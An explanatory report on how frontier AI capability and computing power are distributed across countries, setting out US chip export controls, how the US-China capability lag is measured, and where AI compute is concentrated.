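# Concentration and Diffusion of Frontier AI Across Countries, and What They Mean for Export Controls

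## What the question is and how chip export controls work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In late 2026, most of these models come from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind, and developers in a few other countries are further behind. Training and running such models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls.

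People who agree on that much still disagree about whether one country, two, or a growing number have frontier AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the official American view, calling the United States "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology". The release doesn't measure this lead, and a lead can be three months or three years. The useful measure is the capability lag, the time between when a leader reaches a level of performance and when a follower reaches it.

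The number of countries at the frontier affects what a refusal to sell can achieve. If one country makes all the frontier models and also controls the inputs needed to make them, it can keep every other country away from the frontier by refusing to sell, at the cost of the lost sales. With two countries near the frontier, refusal can probably only slow the follower, and the question becomes how much delay a control causes and at what cost. In a multipolar world, where several countries can each develop frontier AI without another's permission, refusal may do little except send customers to other suppliers. When a foreign supplier takes over sales that a controlled supplier has had to give up, it is called backfilling.

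After the first controls, a member of Congress forwarded to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace the restricted American ones. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replied that it shared concerns about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, but it still widened the controls.

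### Models, compute and the inputs to compute

Concentration is the degree to which frontier models, or an input to them, come from one or a few countries. Diffusion occurs when more countries gain the ability to develop or run models near the frontier. It is distinct from adoption, which is the everyday use of AI. A country whose whole civil service drafts letters with an American chatbot has adopted AI, but it loses the chatbot if the supplier withdraws it.

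Concentration can differ a good deal between making frontier models, owning compute and supplying the inputs to compute. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models, and analysts measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Taiwan fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips but has no frontier developer of its own. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. China has strong model developers but cannot buy those machines. Gulf states are building large data centres around chips they cannot make.

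Chip controls restrict inputs in order to affect models, so their usefulness depends on both. Refusing to sell an input works only at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that their refusal denies the product, and only if every member of the supplier coalition (the smallest group of states whose joint refusal would deny that input) takes part. The value of refusing depends on how far American models are ahead. If Chinese models caught up while the machines stayed scarce, the United States and its partners could keep refusing but would gain little from it. If Chinese firms learned to build the machines while American models were still far ahead, refusing would no longer work, even though there would still be a lead to protect.

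Models can also spread without any chip crossing a border. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Developers that are behind can use distillation, training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chip controls do not stop either, although running a large downloaded model for many users still requires compute.

### From a chip design to a working model

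Engineers at companies such as Nvidia design AI chips with specialised software, arranging tens of billions of transistors on each one. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its layouts to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's most advanced processors.

The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the coarser layers, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes, print the finest. A foundry without EUV can still produce fairly fine features by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but this takes more steps and produces more defective chips.

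The finished processor can multiply numbers much faster than ordinary memory can deliver them, so a packaging firm or the foundry itself next mounts it beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korean companies make most of this memory. Server makers then put the packaged chips into machines, often eight to a machine, and data-centre operators install the machines by the thousand with power, cooling and fast network links.

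To train a model, a developer splits the work across these chips. Each chip processes part of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange results before the next step, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of their arithmetic. Once training ends, the same kinds of chips run the model for its users.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor introduced in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 2.6 × 10²¹ in a month. If the chips sustain 40 per cent of their peak speed, an illustrative training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 97,000 chip-months, or some 32,000 H100s for three months. A few hundred chips that get past export controls therefore contribute little to a run of this size, though tens of thousands may make a large difference.

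The developer can rent this hardware instead of owning it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for large-scale rental to companies headquartered in China. The rule also affects nearly every stage of the supply chain, so Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises data-centre operators, cloud providers, chip designers, foundries and packaging companies to review their compliance.

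### The legal tools

The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), used nearly every tool the agency has. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* sorts the rule's provisions into list entries with licensing requirements, foreign direct product rules, controls on end users and end uses, and limits on what Americans may do.

The Commerce Control List gives each controlled product a code and a set of technical limits. The 2022 rule added codes for fast chips (3A090), for computers that contain them, and for certain chipmaking equipment. An exporter needs a licence to ship a listed item to a listed destination, so the strictness of the control depends mostly on how BIS reviews applications. An applicant facing a presumption of denial should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review has no default outcome. In 2022 BIS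 set a presumption of denial for most applications covering China, with an exception for equipment going to factories there whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. BIS can change the review policy without changing the list, as it did in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200.

BIS expected the 2022 rule to bring 1,700 extra applications a year, but reported a year later that it had received fewer. It did not explain the shortfall, but the likely reason is that companies seldom apply when they expect BIS to refuse.

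The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds an organisation by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed organisation, in some cases for any item that US export rules cover. The 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including seven national supercomputing centres, several universities, the server maker Sugon and the chip designer Phytium.

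End-use controls depend on what the exporter knows. Even an item not covered by strict list controls needs a licence if the exporter knows it will help make chips at a Chinese factory that produces advanced ones. The 2022 rule counted logic chips as advanced if they were of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer. A similar control covers specified items for Chinese supercomputers. BIS can also write to a company to say that a particular sale needs a licence. Americans need a licence to help a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, even if they only service equipment that US export rules don't cover.

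The foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A chip designed in Shanghai, fabricated in Taiwan and bound for a data centre in China can need an American licence even if no American company is a party to the sale and the chip never enters the United States. BIS applies two tests, one for the product and one for the destination. To meet the product test, the chip must exceed the limits on the control list, and it must either be the direct product of specified American technology or software or come from a plant in which a major component is such a product. The destination test in the 2022 rule required that someone in the transaction know that the chip was going to China, or into a computer that was. BIS added further countries in 2023, and the test now covers destinations worldwide, a scope that the November 2026 rule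 keeps, according to Morrison Foerster. Every version covers China, so the foundry in Taiwan needs a licence if the chip meets the product test.

A foundry may not know what a customer's chip is for, so in 2023 BIS published a warning sign for foundries to check. It applies when a design has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory and is for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A foundry that sees this combination has to resolve the doubt about the chip's purpose before shipping it.

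The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its 2022 rule covered foreign-made goods because many supercomputer parts based on American technology come from factories outside the United States, and conventional controls would not have stopped them. The foreign direct product rule solves this problem under American law. In practice, it works because foreign companies need American suppliers and customers, and because their own governments tolerate it. BIS described the chip control as unilateral and committed to replacing it if one of the multilateral export control regimes adopted an equivalent. None of the original rule's tools places a duty on allied governments. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, addresses that gap for chipmaking equipment.

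### Total processing performance

The control list needs a number that separates an AI chip from the processor in a laptop. Since 2023 that number has been total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The basic operation is a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes the formula as

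TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is trillions of multiply-accumulates a second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A speed from a datasheet normally includes the doubling already, so the reader should not double it again. For one H100:

TPP = 990 × 16 = 15,840, or roughly 15,800

Datasheets often list a higher speed for sparse matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rule uses the speed for dense matrices. It multiplies that speed by the bit length of the operation, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it runs faster at lower precision. An H100, for example, performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about the same at both. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the rule uses the highest value.

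The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12 million TPP in total, which TechCrunch put at about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million by 15,840, the TPP of one H100, gives 758, close to TechCrunch's figure.

The threshold for a single chip has been 4,800 since the start, less than a third of the H100's score. In 2022, the controls covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its leading processors with links slow enough to avoid the controls. BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips could train models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and in October 2023 it dropped the link-speed condition.

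The 2023 rule also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could replace each restricted chip with several smaller ones. Under the rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 on 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it needs a licence even though its TPP is only half the 4,800 threshold. A chip with the same TPP on 600 square millimetres has a density of 4. As the rule stood in 2023, a seller could ship that chip to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for an objection.

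TPP does not capture memory speed, which matters a lot when a model is answering users. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The January 2026 policy partly accounts for memory speed. According to the Compute Law Blog, chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

### The controls so far

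The 2023 revision changed which chips need an export licence and which buyers the requirement covers. After credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, BIS extended the requirement to several dozen more countries, where it would generally approve applications, and to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent wherever they operate. The requirement for these companies has applied since November 2023, and BIS restated it in guidance of 31 May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Later steps have focused more on the models trained on the chips and the people who rent them.

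- October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of fast AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making advanced chips.
- October 2023: BIS adopts TPP and performance density and extends licensing to more countries and to Chinese companies abroad.
- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights.
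- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.
- June 2026: A US government directive addresses AI models rather than chips.
- November 2026: BIS restricts large-scale remote access for companies headquartered in China and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, with effect from 19 November, as Morrison Foerster report.

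## How far other countries' models trail the leader

The best Chinese models of 2026 came out about four to eight months after American models that did equally well on the same tests. Some analysts instead compare test scores, find a difference of about 3 per cent, and conclude that the gap has almost closed. These findings conflict less than they appear to, since a difference that size can represent several months of progress. The leading French developer, Mistral, seems to be more than a year behind, and no other country has a recent model near the top of the main rankings.

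### From test scores to months

To measure a capability lag, an evaluator tests many models on a shared set of benchmarks, combines each model's results into one score, and looks up when a model from the leading country first reached the follower's score. Combining the results is the hardest step because some benchmarks are much more difficult than others and few models have taken all of them.

Evaluators mostly borrow from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who answer questions of differing difficulty. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models, uses a simple version. In its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, CAISI (2026) gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

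pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all its results at once. For the May report it had 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and it gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

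The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For one model on one task, the odds are e raised to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, which is 460 points lower:

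ratio of odds = 3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80 per cent of the time, its odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. DeepSeek's odds are 4 / 12.5 = 0.32, so it succeeds 0.32 / 1.32 of the time, or about 24 per cent. CAISI gives a margin of 28 points on each score, which would put DeepSeek's success rate somewhere between 20 and 29 per cent.

On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 89 per cent, so the same gap in ability makes less difference to success rates on easier tasks. The formula also assumes that a single level of ability applies to every subject. But DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and did far worse in cyber, so the 24 per cent describes a typical task from CAISI's mixture and could be quite wrong for any one field.

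The other widely used scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains that Epoch estimates, for each benchmark, the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent and how sharply scores rise with ability. A benchmark that barely separates strong models from weak ones therefore counts for less.

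Comparing a model's score with the dates of earlier American records gives its lag in months. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 157.33. That falls between two record-setting American models, GPT-5.3 Codex, which reached 156.22 on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which reached 158.55 on 5 March. Kimi K3's lag is thus 4.4 months counting from the first American model to surpass it, or 5.3 months counting from the last American record it beat. Scaling01, who calculated a preliminary score before Epoch published one, got the same range. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. The lag would be about seven months at the low end and a little under three at the high end, so an estimate of "five months" for a single model is fairly loose.

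The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. A country's best score doesn't change until its next strong release, so its lag grows by a month every month in between. Analysts who measure on the day of a strong Chinese release will find a smaller lag than those who measure the day before.

### Evidence that the United States keeps its lead

Every model that has set a record on Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a minimum gap of four months and a maximum of 14.

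CAISI found a similar gap. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American models only about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. Epoch's table supports CAISI's estimate for this model, with DeepSeek V4 Pro scoring 149.24 and GPT-5 having reached 150.00 about eight and a half months earlier.

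Epoch rated Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, as the stronger model. Its score of 151.00 put it about five months behind, so CAISI's eight-month estimate partly reflects the choice of model.

CAISI's next full evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as capable in cyber as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That makes the lag about six months overall and a little over four in cyber. The drop from eight months to six may overstate how much the lag shrank, because the July tests did not include abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had done badly in May. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2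 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished programming test.

Kimi K3 seemed to come closer still, so the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested its cyber abilities within a week of its launch. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

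The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to build attacks using 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. None of its attacks could run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best American models achieved this with 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

These are preliminary results from a small number of tests, and the simulated network had no defenders. The institutes also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Customers get versions of those models that refuse more of this work, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore a better guide to what each country's developers can build than to what an ordinary attacker can use.

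### Evidence that the gap is closing

The most quoted figure for convergence is a 2.7 per cent gap between the top American and Chinese models, from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report concludes that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". The figure is based on Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report expresses this 39-point difference as 2.7 per cent.

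The gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk a lot since May 2023, when GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). Most of the catching up happened by February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was five points behind the leading American model. The gap has gone up and down since then, and in March 2026 it was wider than in February 2025.

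A newer series from Bloomberg Intelligence shows the gap between Chinese and US models shrinking steadily. Its analyst Robert Lea put the gap at 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports 6 per cent for June. The October figure compares results on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Lea concluded that such progress casts doubt on how long American technological supremacy can last, which matters for export controls. He also cautioned, as Mint reported, that benchmark rankings can shift quickly. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

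Kimi K3's best results were on the leaderboards. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reports that on launch day, Arena's voters preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, and that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking. It came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Scaling01 calculated that this put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the United States on that index, compared with the four to five months on Epoch's.

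*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that a failure at one or two Chinese companies would not remove China from the race, because dozens of them produce competitive models. The American frontier, by contrast, is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch's scores partly support this argument. By mid-August 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all had models that scored between 155 and 158, the same range as the latest models from xAI, Meta and Google. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had models above 160.

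China's many laboratories make its position sturdier but don't shorten its lag, which depends on its best model. Judging by the same scores, it seems that only two companies held the American lead at that point. By late November the other American developers had moved ahead again on Artificial Analysis's index. Models from Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, ranked above every Chinese model there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

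### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the use of percentages. Stanford's figure of 2.7 per cent is a poor measure of the gap because Arena's ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would lower that figure to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The 300-point lead of 2023 would have meant about 85 per cent. So users do find the two countries' models much closer than they did in 2023.

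The same is true on Epoch's scale. In August 2026 the best American score was 162.48 and the best Chinese score was Kimi K3's 157.33. The 3.2 per cent difference is almost the same as Bloomberg Intelligence's figure two months later, and Kimi K3 was four to five months behind at release. For export controls, the lag in months is more useful than the percentage because controls work by delaying other countries' progress.

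Easy tests further compress the differences between models. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, a benchmark is saturated and its scores no longer separate them. CAISI's July results show how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro's CTF-Archive score is an estimate from part of the test.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Public? | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
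|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | Yes | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in software | Yes | 81% | 75% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | Yes | 71% | 39% | 32% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on browser flaws | Yes | 41% | 21% | – |
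| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | No | 78% | 42% | 44% |

Chinese models are near parity with GPT-5.5 in the first three rows but score about half as well in the last three, so the gap an analyst finds depends on which rows they use.

The difficulty of the tests probably explains this pattern at least as much as whether they are public. The tests with wide gaps mostly require a model to complete a long practical task in which an early mistake can spoil the rest. A common explanation is that developers train on public tests, either deliberately or because the questions are all over the internet. A held-out test avoids this problem because the evaluator keeps it private. PortBench fits this explanation, as does ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that are not public, on which CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 79 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46. But CTF-Archive and ExploitBench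 are public, and the gaps there are just as wide.

Developers publish the tests that suit their models. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 involved images or agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), and that none covered cyber, long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of its index to agents and short coding problems, which helps explain why Kimi K3 looked so close to the leader on that index. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena may also partly reflect how well a company has adapted its model to the site.

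All these comparisons use release dates, which probably understates the American lead. American companies sometimes use a model internally for months before selling it. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company gave it a limited launch in April. Its nearest public counterpart, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to release their models quickly, and adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. That figure is a personal estimate, and it would shrink if Chinese companies also began to hold models back.

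CAISI has an interest in the results of its evaluations, since it is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, which writes the export controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The concern is fair, but CAISI publishes its formula and most of its scores, and Epoch's independent index gives nearly the same lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so any bias toward the American side had little effect on that result.

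### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

The table below uses Epoch's data for a rough check of the lag over time. It lists some of the Chinese models that set a new record among Chinese models. The last two columns show the lag on the day each model came out, counted from release dates in the two ways described for Kimi K3.

| Model | Developer | Release | Epoch score | Months since a US model first surpassed this score | Months since the last US record it beat |
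|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The lag shrank by about three months between December 2025 and July 2026. The American lead in points also shrank, from 8.6 in mid-December to 5.2 after Kimi K3. The analysts who saw China gaining that summer were right about the direction. But DeepSeek-R1 had been even closer to the leader in January 2025, and the lag then grew for most of that year.

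CAISI's May report showed the gap between the two countries widening instead, while Artificial Analysis's index at the time showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI fits a straight line to each country's record-setting models since OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. China has had few such models in CAISI's tests, so one strong release can change the slope of its line. China's line in the May report predates both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

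Judging by the newest figures, the summer's gains do not seem to have lasted. Tom's Hardware reported on 27 November that an Epoch comparison put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The same article gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a gap of 18 points. Some of the widening since July, when Kimi K3 ranked third, comes from a change in method, because Artificial Analysis had added tests in the preceding weeks on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. It is hard to say how much without both versions of the index side by side.

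Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag will reach as much as nine months, because Chinese laboratories are losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. In July, Scaling01 projected from the older Artificial Analysis index that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. Four months later, that already looks doubtful, and a projection of steady widening could also prove wrong.

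In December, ChinaTalk put the lag at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put it at six and a half. ChinaTalk takes its figure mainly from Epoch, and the 80,000 Hours figure, which covers dozens of tests, probably comes from Epoch too, so the two estimates may not be independent. Both pieces also argue that the United States could slow its own AI development without losing its lead, and a large lead supports that argument.

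The lag has moved between about four and eight months over the past year, with no clear trend, and by late 2026 it was probably back near Epoch's long-run average of seven months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that many people in Washington still believe China is about to catch up. She attributes this partly to a habit of counting China's electricity, talent and data as if they were model capabilities.

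The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Epoch's measure of frontier ability rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since September 2024 it has risen by 14 points a year. A seven-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of about 3.5 points and now means a gap of about 8.

Catching the current leader can also take longer than the backward-looking lag implies. Scaling01 estimated in July that the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and Z.ai, would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, eight to nine months after its launch. Epoch later published a score for Moonshot's Kimi K3 that is nearly two points above scaling01's preliminary figure, which would make Moonshot's date somewhat earlier.

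### France, the Gulf and other countries

France's Mistral is the strongest developer outside the United States and China, but it has fallen further behind the American frontier. On Epoch's index, Mistral Large 2 was about three and a half months behind when it came out in July 2024, and Mistral Medium 3 was almost eight months behind in May 2025. Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, scored 142.51, close to the 142.67 that OpenAI's o1 had reached 16 months earlier. Even allowing for the uncertainty in its score, it was at least a year behind. The two Medium models may not be the best Mistral could have built at the time, so the gap could have grown less than these scores indicate.

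Mistral is much closer to the leader on Arena. Its best model had 1,416 points in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, only eight fewer than DeepSeek's and 87 fewer than the leader's. Under the usual formula, voters would prefer the leader's model to Mistral's about 62 per cent of the time. A French company can evidently make a chatbot that people like nearly as much as the best ones, but on the harder tests that separate models on Epoch's scale, Mistral is about where American developers were at the end of 2024.

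Britain's position depends on whether Google DeepMind's models count as British. The laboratory has its headquarters in London, and Epoch lists its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Some of them have set records, including Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. But an American company owns DeepMind, so it does not give Britain a frontier developer that could keep operating without American permission.

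The only Gulf models in Epoch's table are the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The largest, Falcon-180B, scored 111.73 in September 2023, slightly below the Llama 2 model Meta released two months earlier. Epoch's most recent Falcon score, from May 2024, is lower.

Epoch's table, which runs to mid-August 2026, has no models from South Korea, Japan, India or Canada, even though South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Epoch tests only some of the models that are released, so a country missing from the table may still have capable ones. But Epoch is unlikely to have overlooked a model close to the American or Chinese leaders.

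## Where computing power and its supply chain are concentrated

About 72 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers have supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China and about 18 per cent to all other countries. An American company designs most of the chips, but its supply chain depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and several minerals that China refines.

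### Counting a country's compute

The 72 per cent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which used customs records to estimate where AI chips ended up and included the chips China makes for itself. Customs records suit this purpose because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

The American share has been growing. It was 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data. Over the whole period, China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power. Its average chip was therefore only about half as powerful as the world average, partly because of export controls.

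An older estimate, made by Epoch AI in May 2025, is based on where large chip clusters are located. It put about three-quarters of cluster performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. A chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives the same two shares, along with less than 5 per cent for the European Union and 5 per cent for all other countries. However, according to the website *US vs China*, Epoch's list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because outsiders can verify so few Chinese systems.

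Chips can also be counted by their owners' nationality. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides chipmakers' sales among buyers and converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. By this count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American, so the total American share must be higher.

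Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch press figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is roughly 7 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. Their stock grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year from 244,000 at the start of 2024. The world's stock has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, so Chinese companies' share has probably fallen.

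| What Epoch counts | Period | United States | China | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by the country where they end up | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | Chips that companies rent abroad |
| Performance of known clusters by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Most of the world's clusters |
| Chips by the owner's nationality | End of 2025 | more than 71% | about 7% | Smuggled and rented chips |

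The omissions matter more for China than for the United States. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding them would raise China's share of ownership from 7 per cent to nearly 11 per cent. Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these supplied about a fifth of their compute in November 2026. If China's 10 per cent share in the customs count represents the other four-fifths, its share including rented chips is about 12.5 per cent.

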